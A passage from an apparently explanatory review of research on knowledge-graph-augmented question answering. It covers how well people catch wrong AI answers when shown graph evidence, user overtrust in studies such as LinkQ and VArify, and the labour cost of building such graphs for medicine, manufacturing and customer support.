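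*Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering for E-Commerce Customer Support* (2025) describes a system for online retailers that searches a text archive together with a graph of products and past issues.

### Whether people catch wrong answers

No published trial seems to have tested whether people catch more errors in the same language-model answers when they are also shown paths from a knowledge graph. The nearest experiment, in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (2024), used TxGNN, which is not a language model but a graph neural network that suggests existing drugs for other diseases. TxGNN displays paths through a medical graph that connect the drug to the disease, and tests on the model showed that its predictions depended heavily on the relationships it selects for these explanations.

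Twelve medical experts each judged 16 predictions, of which 12 were correct. Some predictions came with paths and others with only a confidence score. When the experts saw paths, their accuracy rose by 46% and their confidence by 49%, but they took longer to decide.

However, overall accuracy doesn't show how often the experts caught the four wrong predictions. Someone who accepted all 16 predictions would score 75% without catching any errors, while someone who rejected all four wrong ones but accepted only six of the correct ones would score 62.5%. The paths may therefore have helped mainly by persuading experts to accept good suggestions, which is a real benefit but different from helping them catch errors. The experiment was also small, with only 48 judgements of wrong predictions across both conditions.

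An earlier study included many more wrong answers but had no comparison group. *Explainable Conversational Question Answering over Heterogeneous Sources via Iterative Graph Neural Networks* (2023) tested EXPLAIGNN, which also doesn't use a large language model to write its answers. Crowdworkers saw 1,200 answers, half of them wrong, each with five pieces of evidence. The researchers excluded judgements that rested on prior knowledge or common sense, or where the question was unclear. In the remaining 771 cases, people could tell whether the answer was right 76.1% of the time. When they felt certain, they were still wrong about a fifth of the time.

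The study's examples show when evidence helps users check an answer. In one, the system answered that the actor Allison Janney played Christy Plunkett, but the evidence showed that she played Bonnie Plunkett, so the user could see the mistake. In another, the question was about the footballer Rivaldo's club in 1999, and the evidence didn't cover that year, so the user couldn't tell whether the answer was right.

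How a system presents its reasoning can also change how many errors people catch. In an experiment reported in *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 204 people a language model's reasoning, either as organised text or as a graph of its argument with the same content. Each person answered 15 questions and could change each answer after seeing the reasoning. For five of the questions, the reasoning supported a wrong answer.

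On verbal logic puzzles, people who saw the graph followed wrong reasoning 14.4 percentage points less often than those who saw text, and the benefit came from the hard puzzles. On visual puzzles, which involved completing a pattern of shapes, people who saw the graph corrected wrong reasoning 23.3 points less often. People liked the graph less than text on the verbal puzzles and more on the visual ones, so a company that chose the display users preferred would have chosen the worse one for both kinds of puzzle.

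These graphs showed the steps of an argument that the model had written, not facts from a database. Paths of triples are also made of words, so they might help in a similar way, but nobody has shown that they do.

### When the display itself inspires trust

LinkQ uses a language model to write SPARQL queries and displays them as diagrams. In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) watched 14 practitioners use it. The researchers included questions LinkQ tended to get wrong and had warned participants that it made mistakes, but participants often trusted the wrong answers.

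Some participants found reasons to believe LinkQ's wrong answers. When it gave *Gladiator* as the Best Picture winner for 2023, one participant remembered that the film was old but suggested that its sequel might explain the date. Another accepted that Google Chrome had no recorded vulnerabilities, reasoning that it probably had good support. People who knew graphs well inspected the queries carefully, but tended to believe the answer if the query looked right. The participants' favourite feature was a diagram showing what the system was doing at each moment, and the researchers suspect that it contributed most to their overconfidence.

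The study had no control group, so it can't show that the diagrams increased trust. People also rely too much on chatbots that don't use graphs. In a small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT in 9 of the 13 cases where it was wrong.

Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, planted errors in a system that answers questions from FoodAtlas, a graph about food, chemicals and disease. For example, they changed the model's instructions to swap the meanings of positive and negative links between chemicals and diseases. Five students checked the answers against tables of retrieved triples. The students tended to anchor on the answer they had already read and to trust the structured evidence too much.

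Lee and colleagues then built an interface that displays the evidence before the answer and lets users correct a faulty search. Six people with food-science experience used it to trace some discrepancies to their source, and they used their own knowledge to spot gaps in the graph. The study didn't measure whether they caught more errors than they would have with the tables.

Missing evidence remained the hardest problem. When someone asked the first version why spinach is good for gout, it recognised gout but not spinach, and the only sign was that the table had no row for spinach. A user who doesn't already know a fact can't notice that it is missing from the retrieved evidence.

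A language model can sometimes catch such failures first. *Fact Finder* (2024) deliberately ran the wrong query for each of 69 questions, and GPT-4o declined to answer 65 of them. But irrelevant results like these are much easier to recognise than an outdated dose for the right medicine.

### What the favourable cases would cost to repeat

The influenza system covers one illness and one group of remedies, so a small team could check every passage. Its users ask a limited range of questions, such as those about doses and side effects, so prewritten queries are enough. If checking a passage took ten minutes, all 1,294 would take about 216 hours, which may be an underestimate because the graph has roughly 15 relationships per passage. Two researchers also had to screen 727 publication records to find the sources. A graph of all medicine built to the same standard would need this work for thousands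 of diseases, and again whenever the evidence changed.

Building the manufacturing graph requires less reading, since most of its contents can come from a company's own records of its models and datasets. Bayer and colleagues adapted an existing vocabulary for describing machine-learning models and have published their prototype. The main burden would be recording every new model and recomputing its explanations. Each question also takes several calls to the language model.

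LinkedIn already had an archive of past tickets, and because support questions recur, one recorded solution can help many times. A company with a new product or poorly written tickets would have less useful material for a graph. To find out whether the graph was worth its cost, the company would also need a third group of staff who searched the same tickets as text.

Reusing existing graphs takes less work than building new ones. *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks* (Joy and Su, 2026) connects language models to more than sixty biomedical sources through a shared service instead of building its own graph. The user then depends on other people to correct and update the facts. Automatic construction also saves labour. FoodAtlas draws on more than 155,000 papers, more than a small team could have checked by hand. But one of Lee and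 colleagues' participants found what looked like an extraction error while using it, and recognising the error took knowledge of food science.
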